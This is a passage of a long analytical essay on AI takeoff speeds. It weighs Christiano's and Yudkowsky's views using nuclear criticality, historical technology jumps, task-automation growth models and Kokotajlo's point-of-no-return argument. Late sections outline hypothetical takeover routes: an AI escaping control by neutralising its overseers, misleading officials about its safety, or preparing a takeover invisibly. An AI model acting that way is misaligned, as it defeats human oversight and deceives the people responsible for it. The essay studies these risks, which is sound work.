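| Time left before the threshold | *k* | Total neutrons from each starting neutron |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 1 |
| 8 years | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 4 years | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 year | 0.9 | 10 |
| about 5 weeks | 0.99 | 100 |
| about 4 days | 0.999 | 1,000 |

Output rises from 1 to 10 over the first nine years, then from 10 to 1,000 in the tenth, which is 99% of the total rise. Someone who looked at output after nine years might expect another modest gain in the tenth.

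The pile passes Christiano's doubling test. Its output doubles between eight and four years before the threshold, and it doesn't double within a single year until two years before. If world output followed this curve, takeoff would be slow by his definition. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also requires that the early output be too small to matter, and he remarked that the early nuclear experiments had very little net power output.

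Suppose AI output follows the same curve but starts at 0.01% of the rest of the economy. It reaches 1% about five weeks before the threshold and equals the rest of the economy about nine hours before. No statistical agency would notice in time. It therefore matters a great deal how much AI earns while its feedback is still weak, and we can't learn that from the pile.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't make growth fast at once. With *k* at 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. In a pile this doesn't take long, because a generation lasts a small fraction of a second. If a generation of AI research took a week, the doubling would take about thirteen years. With *k* at 1.1, it would take about seven weeks. Christiano's view that slow self-improvement comes years before fast self-improvement implies that *k* will rise slowly past 1.

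Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect a larger step. In one of his scenarios, an AI helps to build a better AI, and the excited developers give the new AI ten times as many chips while they argue about whether to warn anyone. That could take *k* from slightly below 1 to well above it. The physicists in Chicago had calculated where their pile's threshold was and could control how quickly the pile approached it, but AI developers may be unable to do either.

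### The atomic bomb and the money spent on it

Christiano's general reply is that big jumps happen where people have spent little or were trying to improve something else. This explains the Flyer and Bitcoin well but the atomic bomb poorly, because governments had spent heavily on explosives for centuries. He had always treated the bomb as the biggest exception, though he put the Manhattan Project at only a couple of percent of all spending on munitions.

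The size of the jump depends on what one measures. Grace reports that, over about a thousand years, explosives improved from around half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equals roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it did not find that nuclear weapons were clearly more cost-effective, though its evidence on cost is weak. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of answer when he asked Christiano, somewhat sarcastically, whether he would dismiss the bomb too, since one can always find a graph on which it looks like business as usual.

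In a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argued that people wrongly attribute the atomic bomb's suddenness entirely to the physics of critical mass, when scaling up uranium and plutonium production was also part of the progress. Another objected that this meant choosing the measure and the period to fit a story. Production did grow over several years, but this gives Christiano's argument little support. Half the plutonium needed for a bomb couldn't make a working one, so the project had nothing useful to deliver until it was nearly finished.

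Grace lists several possible explanations for the jump, including a new physical phenomenon, a massive investment and a mechanism with a threshold. The most awkward one for Christiano is that physicists realised late that a bomb was possible. By then it was already worth building at enormous expense, so nobody had missed a chance to build a cheaper and weaker one ten years before. His argument about investment is sound when people know roughly what they are trying to build, but it fails if an important discovery is still missing.

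### How often technologies jump

Both sides can choose their examples, so a count of past jumps is useful. The AI Impacts researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, using their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They then chose measurements with historical data they could find, estimated the earlier rate of progress, and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it gained 100 years of progress in five, and they recorded a jump of 95 years.

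They called a jump robust if they judged it clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend. Their 38 trends covered about 21 areas, including bridges and syphilis.

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Jumps found |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years of progress | 20 | 88 |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39 |
| Robust, at least 10 years | 16 | 20 |
| Robust, at least 100 years | 12 | 14 |

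About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, they treat this as a loose upper bound for technology in general. It is close to the one in three chance that Christiano gave a fast takeoff, but the two numbers measure different things, since the study counts jumps at any time in a trend's long history. Large, robust jumps happened about once per thousand years of trend history, which would give a trend about a 3% chance of one over any thirty years. This understates the modern rate, since nine of the ten events that caused these jumps have happened since the 1850s.

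Many of those events had little economic value. The Great Eastern, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, against a previous record of about one mile, but it was inaccurate, wore out its barrels and carried a small payload. For short messages, the first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month, and a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

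These cases support Christiano's claim that a new technology usually has to improve before it matters. But Yudkowsky's argument requires a jump much smaller than a hundred years of progress. AI has improved so quickly that a jump of ten years, or even five, could take it from a useful assistant to something nobody can control. The relevant figure is therefore closer to 53%, the share of trends with a jump of ten years or more, though this is also an upper bound and includes jumps that may not be real.

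The study's two AI cases provide only limited evidence. The study found no jump equal to ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Yudkowsky had expected steps from IBM's Deep Blue and DeepMind's neural networks, but the study would not have counted a step of six years. It also found no ten-year jump from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew many researchers to neural networks in 2012, but it had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison.

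Grace also noticed that people could have foreseen some jumps. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must reach several thousand miles an hour before it starts coasting. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the first intercontinental missile would far outpace every bomber. People who follow the right technical trend might likewise see an AI threshold coming, even if economic statistics show no sign of it.

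### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that very profitable technologies rarely jump in this way. He expects AI to do so anyway, because he thinks today's leading systems are the wrong kind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by imitating human text, and Byrnes doubts that any amount of extra data, training or surrounding software will turn them into superintelligence. He expects somebody to find a different learning method, closer to the brain's, in perhaps 5 to 25 years.

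His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system made of about 100 million similar units. That one design learned farming, science and rocketry without further changes. Decades of research have not explained how it works, so he thinks an important discovery is still missing, as one was before the atomic bomb surprised people.

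If Byrnes is right, language models are not precursors in the sense used here, because they don't share much of the technology that matters. The real precursors will be obscure research programs that nobody pays much for. Language models could earn a fortune, but Byrnes doesn't treat their revenue as evidence about how the takeoff will go. He explicitly rejects Christiano's prediction of a four-year doubling. Language models might still produce one before the new method arrives, in which case Christiano's prediction would come true, but not for the reason he gives.

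Byrnes guesses that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system that seems irrelevant to superintelligence. He expects this to take two years at most, and possibly less than a week if a single training run crosses the whole range. The AI need not improve itself along the way. By contrast, he says that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a rapid takeoff, involves millions of person-years of research over the same range.

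Byrnes thinks the range is so short because of how the new system learns. A language model gains human-level skills easily by imitating people, so it is useful early, but imitation also makes it harder to go far beyond human knowledge. A system that learns more as people do has to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and making it far better than any human took very little more.

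Few people will pay for an early version of the new system until it can do something language models can't. Byrnes also expects the new method to need so little computing power that its developers won't have to sell anything to fund the next step. He thinks a consumer graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. Engineers would do better to spend their time improving the current model than preparing it for customers.

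A long reply under the essay made Christiano's case against this, arguing that people will build an inefficient version first, combine it with language models, and train it on a huge cluster of chips more than a year before anyone can do the same on a graphics card. The reply also questioned the comparison with games, since programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and AlphaZero probably needed 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman. It added that even the core of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers still needed years to get from there to today's systems.

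Byrnes replies that something specific would have to slow progress down, and he can't see what it would be. Brain researchers have already published about 100,000 papers that would help anyone who got stuck. In July 2026 he added a note to the essay pointing to his later post on progress in language models, where he argues that people exaggerate how much these models have gained from a long series of small improvements to their algorithms. He attributes any such gains to the models' heavy dependence on data and computing power, which he thinks a brain-like system wouldn't share.

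Byrnes expects language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming libraries. If they turn out to be better at research than he expects, they might help find the new learning method, and their usefulness would then be part of the run-up to takeoff. Byrnes isn't sure he would care, since he is mainly worried about what happens once the method exists.

Much depends on how many chips the first working version needs. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that AI companies have already scaled up, so any leading lab willing to bet on a new method could quickly train a system the size of a human brain. It also argues that labs won't take that risk while language models keep improving with scale.

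Byrnes estimates that the computing needed is about a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. If the first version is a thousand times less efficient than he expects, a skilled human-level system would take about as much computing as GPT-4 did. A strongly superhuman one would then take 30 to 300 times more, if the reply's estimate for AlphaZero carries over. A company that already owned enough chips could train it in its next run. If the company had to build new data centres first, the weaker system might be the best available for a year or more, and somebody would have a reason to sell it.

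## Why automating some tasks may yield little until most are automated

Growth economists have a precise version of Yudkowsky's point that the slow stages of production limit total output. It explains how very capable AI could exist in an almost unchanged economy, and lets us roughly calculate how much of the world's work AI could do before the effect was noticeable in growth figures.

### From one job to a whole economy

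A radiologist who spends 15 minutes on each patient's scans and another 15 on everything else, such as procedures and conversations with other doctors, gets through 16 patients in an eight-hour day. If AI reads the scans perfectly and for free, the number rises to 32. If reading had taken 27 of the 30 minutes, the number would rise to 160.

The number of patients seen each day is proportional to 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the work that AI takes over. Starting from 16 patients a day, automating the first tenth of the work adds fewer than two, while going from 80% to 90% adds 80. Economists call tasks complements when doing one far better adds little unless the others also improve.

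The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses radiologists as an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Jones attributes this to the fact that they do much more than read scans. He expects pay to fall where AI can do the entire job, as may happen to Uber drivers with self-driving cars. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes the mechanism. A worker who hands some tasks to a machine can concentrate on the others, and each remaining task becomes more valuable because the rest of the job is done well.

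The hospital may gain less than the radiologist's extra capacity suggests. If its scanners and nurses can handle only 20 patients a day, it treats just a quarter more patients and the radiologist has time to spare. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a theory of this kind of production, named after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) recounts that these rubber seals became brittle in record cold and leaked, and the shuttle exploded.

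In Kremer's theory, a product's value depends on how well workers do each step, multiplied together. If a product takes ten steps and workers achieve 90% on each, it has 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its potential value. An AI that does one step perfectly raises this share by about 4 percentage points. If AI already does the other nine steps perfectly, perfecting the tenth adds 10 points.

Jones applied a similar idea to whole countries in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (2007). He argued that income per person in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest partly because a problem at one point in a chain of production can cut the output of the whole chain.

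Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model of automation across an entire economy in 2019. Charles Jones goes through it in a 2025 lecture with the same title as the original paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Total output *Y* depends on the amount *y*ᵢ that the economy produces of each task *i*:

*Y* = (∫₀¹ *y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) d*i*)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The integral adds up all the tasks in the economy, numbered from 0 to 1, so the tasks from 0 to 0.3 are 30% of the total. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tasks are complements when σ is below one. When σ is zero, total output equals the output of the scarcest task, so doing more of any other task does not raise total output.

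The formula is easiest to understand when σ is one half. Both exponents are then −1, so output is 1 divided by the average of 1/*y*ᵢ. Average speed over a journey works the same way. A driver who covers the first 30 miles of a 60-mile trip at 30 miles an hour has already used an hour, so the average for the whole trip cannot reach 60 miles an hour, however fast the rest is.

### What free tasks are worth

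Suppose the economy starts with one unit of every task, output is 1, and σ is one half. If AI makes half of the tasks ten times more abundant, output rises to about 1.82. If it makes them a hundred times more abundant, output rises to about 1.98, and with an unlimited supply it reaches 2. At this σ, an unlimited supply of a share *s* of tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*), if everything else stays the same.

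The result depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula as (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Because some tasks matter more than others, *s* is the share of national income that pays for the tasks that become free. The last column below is for an elasticity of 0.5, with the people who did those tasks moving to the others.

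| Share of tasks made free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 0.5, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one, free output of a single task would make total output infinite. Nobody believes that free output of software or anything else would do this, which is one reason economists think the elasticity is lower.

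Freed workers make a large difference because they can move to the tasks that have not improved, which limit total output. If people used to do every task and AI takes half, there are twice as many people for each remaining task. Output then rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*), whatever the elasticity. This assumes that people can do any job. An accountant cannot become an electrician in a week, so the columns with fixed inputs are better guides to the first year or two after a breakthrough, and the last column to the decades after it.

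The table's figures also depend on having unlimited machines, but AI needs chips and electricity. When σ is one half, output is 1/(*s*²/*K* + (1 − *s*)²/*L*), where *K* is the amount of work machines can do and *L* the amount people can do. If machines can do 100 times as much work as people, automating half the tasks still multiplies output by nearly 4, but automating 90% multiplies it by about 55 instead of the table's 100, and automating 99% by about 101 instead of 10,000. Jones calls this dilution, because the same machines have to cover more tasks as automation increases.

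The gains may come even later than this arithmetic suggests, because AI rarely makes a task free as soon as it can do it. A firm switches from people to machines when the machines become slightly cheaper. Jones and Tonetti show that if this happens smoothly, the switch adds nothing to productivity, since the firm's costs are about the same just before and after. The benefit comes over the following years, as the machines keep improving at tasks where people would not have improved.

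### Consequences for each side

If AI does a tenth of the economy's tasks for free and nobody changes jobs, output rises by about 5%, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Spread over five years, that adds roughly one percentage point a year to growth, which statisticians could easily mistake for an ordinary upswing. Software is about 2% of American output, so Jones estimates that even an unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer. People who expect a fast takeoff can therefore cite complementarity between tasks to explain why a very capable AI seems to do little for growth.

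Larger automated shares favor Christiano's side. Output follows the same curve as Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, 1/(1 − *s*), but the pile's early output was negligible, while here the starting value of 1 stands for everything the world produces. Suppose AI takes over tasks at a steady pace and finishes after ten years, with an elasticity of one half and other inputs fixed. Output grows by 11% in the first year and 20% in the fifth, and it doubles in the ninth. It triples in the four years before the ninth.

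This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. In the same toy economy, the takeoff is slow whenever full automation takes at least four years. If full automation takes three years, output rises by only half before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is fast.

Whether the takeoff is slow or fast depends on how quickly freed workers change jobs, as well as on how quickly tasks are automated. Suppose the elasticity is 0.2, automation takes ten years and the economy also grows by its usual 3% a year. If nobody changes jobs, output rises by only about two thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If freed workers move to the remaining tasks at once, output nearly quadruples over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. Workers would have some of the ten years to move, so the truth would probably lie between these cases.

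Complementarity can therefore make precursors hard to notice if they cover only a small part of the economy, or if the whole process is too fast for growth and job changes to keep up. It would do much less to mask the effect of an AI that does half the world's work for five years. Yudkowsky's most extreme AI avoids weak links by building its own factories and doing every task itself. But an AI that can do 90% of those tasks would normally come first, and in the table, such an AI multiplies output by ten even with an elasticity of one half and nobody changing jobs. His scenario requires that this earlier AI be replaced almost immediately or that nobody use it.

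Complementarity also weakens the profit motive in Christiano's argument. When a task becomes abundant, competition pushes its price down, and more of the economy's income goes to whoever does the scarce tasks. For example, computers have become far more powerful and are now almost everywhere, but according to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that pays for computing equipment and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

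### Why past automation did not speed up growth

American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years. Machines took over a great many tasks in that time, but electricity, engines and computers never changed the rate for long. The model of Aghion and his co-authors offers an explanation. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. People crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which raises output as if the workforce were growing by θ/(1 − σ) a year, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If θ is 2% and σ is one half, that rate is 4%. Growth stays steady, and speeds up only if machines take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

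For a doubling every four years, machines would have to take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year at an elasticity of 0.5, or about 12% at 0.3. As Jones says, the model's steady growth occurs in the long run, when machines already do nearly all tasks, so it may not describe today's economy well. The model still suggests watching how quickly AI takes over new tasks, because growth can be 2% even when many tasks are already automated.

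### Jones and Tonetti's projections

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, built a model that fits this theory to American history and projects it forward. They used government statistics on output, workers and equipment for private business from 1950 to 2023, and separate figures for agriculture, computers, cars, retail and software. No agency records which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each part of the economy and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different decades. Based on its answers, machines did 33% of tasks across private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

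They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. They also estimated that if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then (output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain) would not have happened. For example, better looms alone would have done little for an economy in which people still kept all the accounts by hand.

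Jones and Tonetti's main elasticity was 0.3, partly because a review of many earlier estimates found about that number for how easily machines as a whole replace workers as a whole. Other recent estimates are higher, between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that all of these are upper limits on the number they need, because the estimates also include firms moving whole tasks from people to machines when machines become cheaper. A July review on the *Bayesian Investor* blog gives the model's newer elasticity as 0.2.

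To project the future, Jones and Tonetti added research to their model. In it, society spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which make machines much better and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel, and the weak links slow it down.

In one set of simulations by Jones and Tonetti, AI continues the historical pattern. Their January 2026 draft put output per person 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In March they lowered the 2060 gain to 13%, with growth reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. Jones's slides from May, the latest version, show gains of 4%, 15% and 38% at three undated points on the curve. Growth in those slides rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, 2.6% and then 3.0%, so slowly that the 15% gain can hardly come before 2060. In all three versions, output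 per person is a few per cent above trend in 2040 and at most about a fifth above it in 2060.

Jones and Tonetti also tried different assumptions about the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do a few per cent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year. In the March draft, these futures look almost identical for the next 75 years, so it would take a very long time to tell from growth figures which one is coming.

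The fastest scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", assumes that machines in every industry improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. In the May slides, growth starts at 4.7%, passes 7.3% and reaches 13%, which *Bayesian Investor* dates to 2040. Income per person is by then about 3.2 times what the old trend would give, and it later reaches 23.5 times. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is not a serious forecast, but it shows that nothing except such tasks limits growth in the model.

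This scenario would be a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, because growth climbs through 13% and then past 19%. However, it starts with growth at more than twice the rate the American economy has actually had, because it assumes the whole economy has always been like the computer industry. It is therefore better read as an illustration of what very fast automation would do once it began.

How fast growth rises depends on how strongly extra output feeds back into more output through research and automation. Jones and Tonetti call the strength of this feedback Φ (phi), and growth eventually explodes if Φ is above one. They estimate Φ by dividing the rate at which machines take over tasks by 1 − σ, adding the rate at which people improve at their tasks, and dividing the total by the growth rate of output. The historical figures give (1.7%/0.7 + 0.5%)/3%, or about 1, and the computer industry's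 figures give about 2.

The historical case is close to the boundary of one, above which growth eventually explodes. The March draft puts the value more exactly at 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year, or a doubling almost exactly every four years, but only after a very slow climb. The January draft put it above one. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives about 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even if AI only continued past trends. The model's prediction about an eventual explosion is therefore much less certain than its prediction that nothing dramatic will happen in the next few decades.

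ChatGPT's judgements are a weakness too, and the January draft calls them the key weak link. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the measured lead of machines over people in the private business sector would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the paper's inferences about the past would no longer hold.

### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

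In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) considers the January draft a very reasonable study of past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform growth, since its model would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. AI may change some of the numbers that the model holds fixed. For example, the model assumes that research becomes harder at a constant rate as ideas accumulate, but AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. Coey admits that the evidence for this is still mostly anecdotal.

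A bigger problem is that the model has only human workers and machines, but AI may become more like a worker. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment. If digital workers could do every task a person can, the elasticity would stop mattering, because the economy could spread people and digital workers evenly over all tasks and none would be scarce. With ten digital workers for every person, each as good as a person, every task would have eleven times as much labour, and output would rise elevenfold if materials and energy kept up.

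Bayesian Investor makes the same point about the model's slow growth, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The disagreement is then mostly about when AI and robots will be able to do the remaining tasks. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general work around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti gave examples of work that people will probably keep for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping someone with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth.

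The blogger's evidence is stronger for office work than for physical work. AI systems have rapidly become able to finish longer tasks on a computer, and the blogger argues that robots will follow the same pattern because their software now learns general skills. This is plausible but far from established. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample, since people still do most of the driving more than twenty years after driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005. But those cars mostly came before AI that learns general skills, so they may be a poor guide to what happens next. The blogger also points out that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

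Even if AI can do every office task, physical work would limit the gains for a while. *Conversable Economist* reports Jones's calculation that replacing all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19%. That matches the formula for free tasks with an elasticity of 0.2. The calculation assumes that displaced office workers don't move into physical jobs. If they took up nursing, building and repairs, the gain would be a good deal larger, though many of them would need years of training. Land, energy and natural resources would still be scarce, and *Bayesian Investor* expects energy to be the main limit once labour no longer is.

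Other economists have built models in which automation can overcome weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, reports that in a growth model with bottlenecks by Davidson and colleagues, growth could still become explosive if automation advanced quickly enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn tasks from data, and when tasks are complements, the economy directs more capital to the tasks that lack data. Automation therefore keeps spreading, which outweighs the Baumol effect, the tendency of slowly improving work to take up a growing share of spending. This result depends on machines being able to learn the awkward tasks from more data, which may not be true of tasks such as caring for someone with dementia.

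### Working around a weak link

Firms and researchers also respond to weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across the whole economy, while Coey expects firms to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The incentive to do so grows as AI takes over other tasks. Suppose the elasticity is one half and people do one tenth of all tasks. If the economy has one unit of every task, doubling the output of that tenth raises total output by about 5%. Once AI has made the other nine tenths free, the same improvement doubles total output. Similarly, a robot that could do the last few jobs in a warehouse would be worth far more once AI did the rest.

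AI may also help people with the work it can't do alone. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines do each task, but Coey points out that people often use AI as a partner. If AI made half of all tasks free and made people 20% faster at the other half, output would rise to 2.4 times its old level, compared with 2 times without the speedup.

A firm can also get around a weak link by reordering a job so that the steps AI can do come together. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, studied jobs as sequences of steps. If AI can do five steps of a ten-step job, someone has to give it instructions and check its work five times when those steps alternate with human ones, but only once when they come in a row. They found that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones, and more common in jobs where the steps suited to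 AI sit close together. Existing jobs may not show how much AI will eventually be worth, because people designed them around human workers.

Reorganising work makes partial automation more valuable, which supports Christiano's argument, but it takes time and may cost money before it brings a return, which weakens it. In Demirer and colleagues' model, better AI can temporarily lower the benefit, much as productivity in some firms dips while they reorganise around a new technology. Gans and Goldfarb found that a firm may have to automate several tasks together even if AI improves smoothly, so it may adopt AI suddenly. Different firms would reach that point at different times, which would make total adoption smoother. But if thousands of firms rely on the same few AI models, a single new release could lead many of them to automate in the same year.

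Redesign also makes past data harder to use. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, showed that researchers who compare wages in jobs more and less exposed to AI can get even the direction of its effect wrong if they assume the jobs stay the same. Jones thinks the big economic gains may take thirty years instead of five, though he warns that weak links could bring the harms much sooner.

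## Whether dangerous AI could come before economic growth

Christiano could be right that weaker AI will be profitable and speed up the economy before takeoff-level AI exists, but that growth could still come too late to be a useful warning. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that this is reasonably likely. He thought safety depends on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this point would probably come well before any visible disaster. It could come when developers deploy a dangerous system, when they finish training it, or years earlier if weaker systems have already sent things off course. It may also be a long period in which people gradually lose influence.

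He claimed that world output is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come, but not that this point must come before growth speeds up. He found Christiano's scenario plausible too, and allowed that growth might speed up years before the point of no return.

### Two abilities and two lags

Faster economic growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI progress. Each requires certain AI abilities and follows them after a lag, and both the abilities and the lags may differ between the two. Kokotajlo compared forecasting AI from trends in economic output to forecasting the world's fossil fuel use from a graph of its temperature.

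Suppose that AI able to double the growth rate exists in 2030 but takes five years to spread through the economy, so growth speeds up in 2035. Suppose also that AI able to cause a point of no return doesn't exist until 2033 but needs only one year to cause it. The point of no return then comes in 2034, a year before growth speeds up, even though the dangerous AI was developed three years after the useful one.

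Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on anyone who expects dangerous AI and economic growth to arrive at about the same time, since they would have to show that the abilities each requires and the lags before each appears match closely. He wrote that "variance and uncertainty are on my side". That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust economic output as a signal, but it is no reason to think that either would come first.

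He also considered the objection that AI has many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so output should rise at least a little first. He answered that growth speeds up only if AI takes over an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that an AI able to do that much could probably also cause a point of no return.

The formula for free tasks gives a rough estimate of the effect on measured growth. If 30% of tasks became free over five years and nobody changed jobs, growth would rise by about 3 percentage points a year with an elasticity of 0.3, and by about 7 points with an elasticity of 0.5. Most people would notice that. If an AI needed to do only a tenth of human tasks to cause a point of no return, growth would rise much less, and the rise could be mistaken for an ordinary boom. Kokotajlo's answer is therefore much stronger if a dangerous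 AI needs only a narrow set of skills.

### The fork

Kokotajlo sketched a more general argument that output is a bad signal whether the skills that matter for gaining power arrive together or separately. If they are so closely related that they arrive together, AI would go from doing nothing important to doing everything badly and expensively, and then to doing everything well and cheaply. Takeoff would be fast, and output growth would speed up only around or after the point of no return. If the skills arrive separately, those that matter in politics or war might come before or after those that raise output.

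Even if the skills arrive together, output could give warning before AI becomes dangerous. Christiano expects AI to become very valuable while it still does everything badly and expensively. In the earlier example of a general AI whose cost halves every year, law firms start using it three years before the clerks' employers do, even though all its skills arrive at once. Output would give no warning only if this early stage were short, and the fork doesn't show that it would be. If the skills arrive separately, the fork shows only that either kind could come first. To argue that the danger is likely to come first, Kokotajlo needs reasons to think that gaining influence is easier or quicker than raising world output.

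### Why influence may need less than growth

One reason dangerous AI could come before economic growth is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and become cheaper later. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs in many firms more cheaply than people can. But Kokotajlo suggested that a single very capable AI costing a million dollars a day could become the power behind a political faction.

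A million dollars a day would also pay about 3,650 office workers at $50 an hour, so a firm would buy such a system only if it replaced thousands of people. A faction that wants to outmanoeuvre its rivals would not need the system to replace workers, and it could spend the roughly $365 million a year without a detectable effect on world output.

Economic growth may also take longer than seizing power. Companies have to design products and robots, test them, build factories and compete with established firms that paid for their equipment long ago. Kokotajlo pointed out that Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, and that many wars are shorter. He conceded that others are longer, but he expected politics to move faster than war.

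An AI that wanted to escape human control might only need to neutralise the people who would otherwise correct it, without conquering or governing anyone, because it could then take its time. In 2020 Kokotajlo described these people as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, the AI would have to persuade officials that it had worked, and respected people would probably already be telling them so. This scenario is harder to imagine now that mainstream economists such as Jones lecture on catastrophic risk from AI.

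People could also cause a point of no return with weaker AI. A company or government that dismisses the risks might use its latest systems to win the argument about them. Persuasive AI might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer agree on what to do. Kokotajlo's list also includes great powers that keep their AI research off the market, and research tools that improve faster than firms can put them to use. One reader of the essay added, and Kokotajlo agreed, that an AI might prepare a takeover without paying anyone, in which case the preparations would not show up in GDP.

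Kokotajlo argued that having several such routes makes it more likely that at least one comes before growth. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give about a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. But these routes are not independent, because several of them require an AI that is extremely good at persuading people. If that ability turns out to be hard to build, all of those routes become less likely. He called his list a brainstorm, and it is better evidence that danger could come first than that it will.

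Christiano's point about profit applies to some of these abilities too. Advertisers, law firms and campaign managers would pay well for an AI slightly less persuasive than the dangerous one, so somebody would probably sell it. But an ability can be both lucrative and dangerous without making the economy much more productive. If all soft-drink companies buy the same persuasive AI, for example, they may spend more to win customers from one another while people drink about as much as before.

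### European power before industrial growth

Kokotajlo offered European expansion as a precedent. By 1700, he wrote, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and controlled or pushed around many coastal kingdoms they did not rule. On the graph he used, world output in 1700 still seemed to follow the trend it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850.

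Around the year 1000, nobody could have known whether Western powers, Eastern powers or no one would dominate the world. Kokotajlo thought that by 1700 the answer was fairly clear, and the rest of the world could do little to change it. Christiano had once described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied that, by this comparison, something like the colonial conquests should happen before growth speeds up.

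In the comments under the essay, Christiano replied that European growth was already unusual by 1700. He used population figures from the Maddison Project, a collection of historical estimates. Before industrialisation, extra output mostly went to feeding more people, so population is a rough guide to output.

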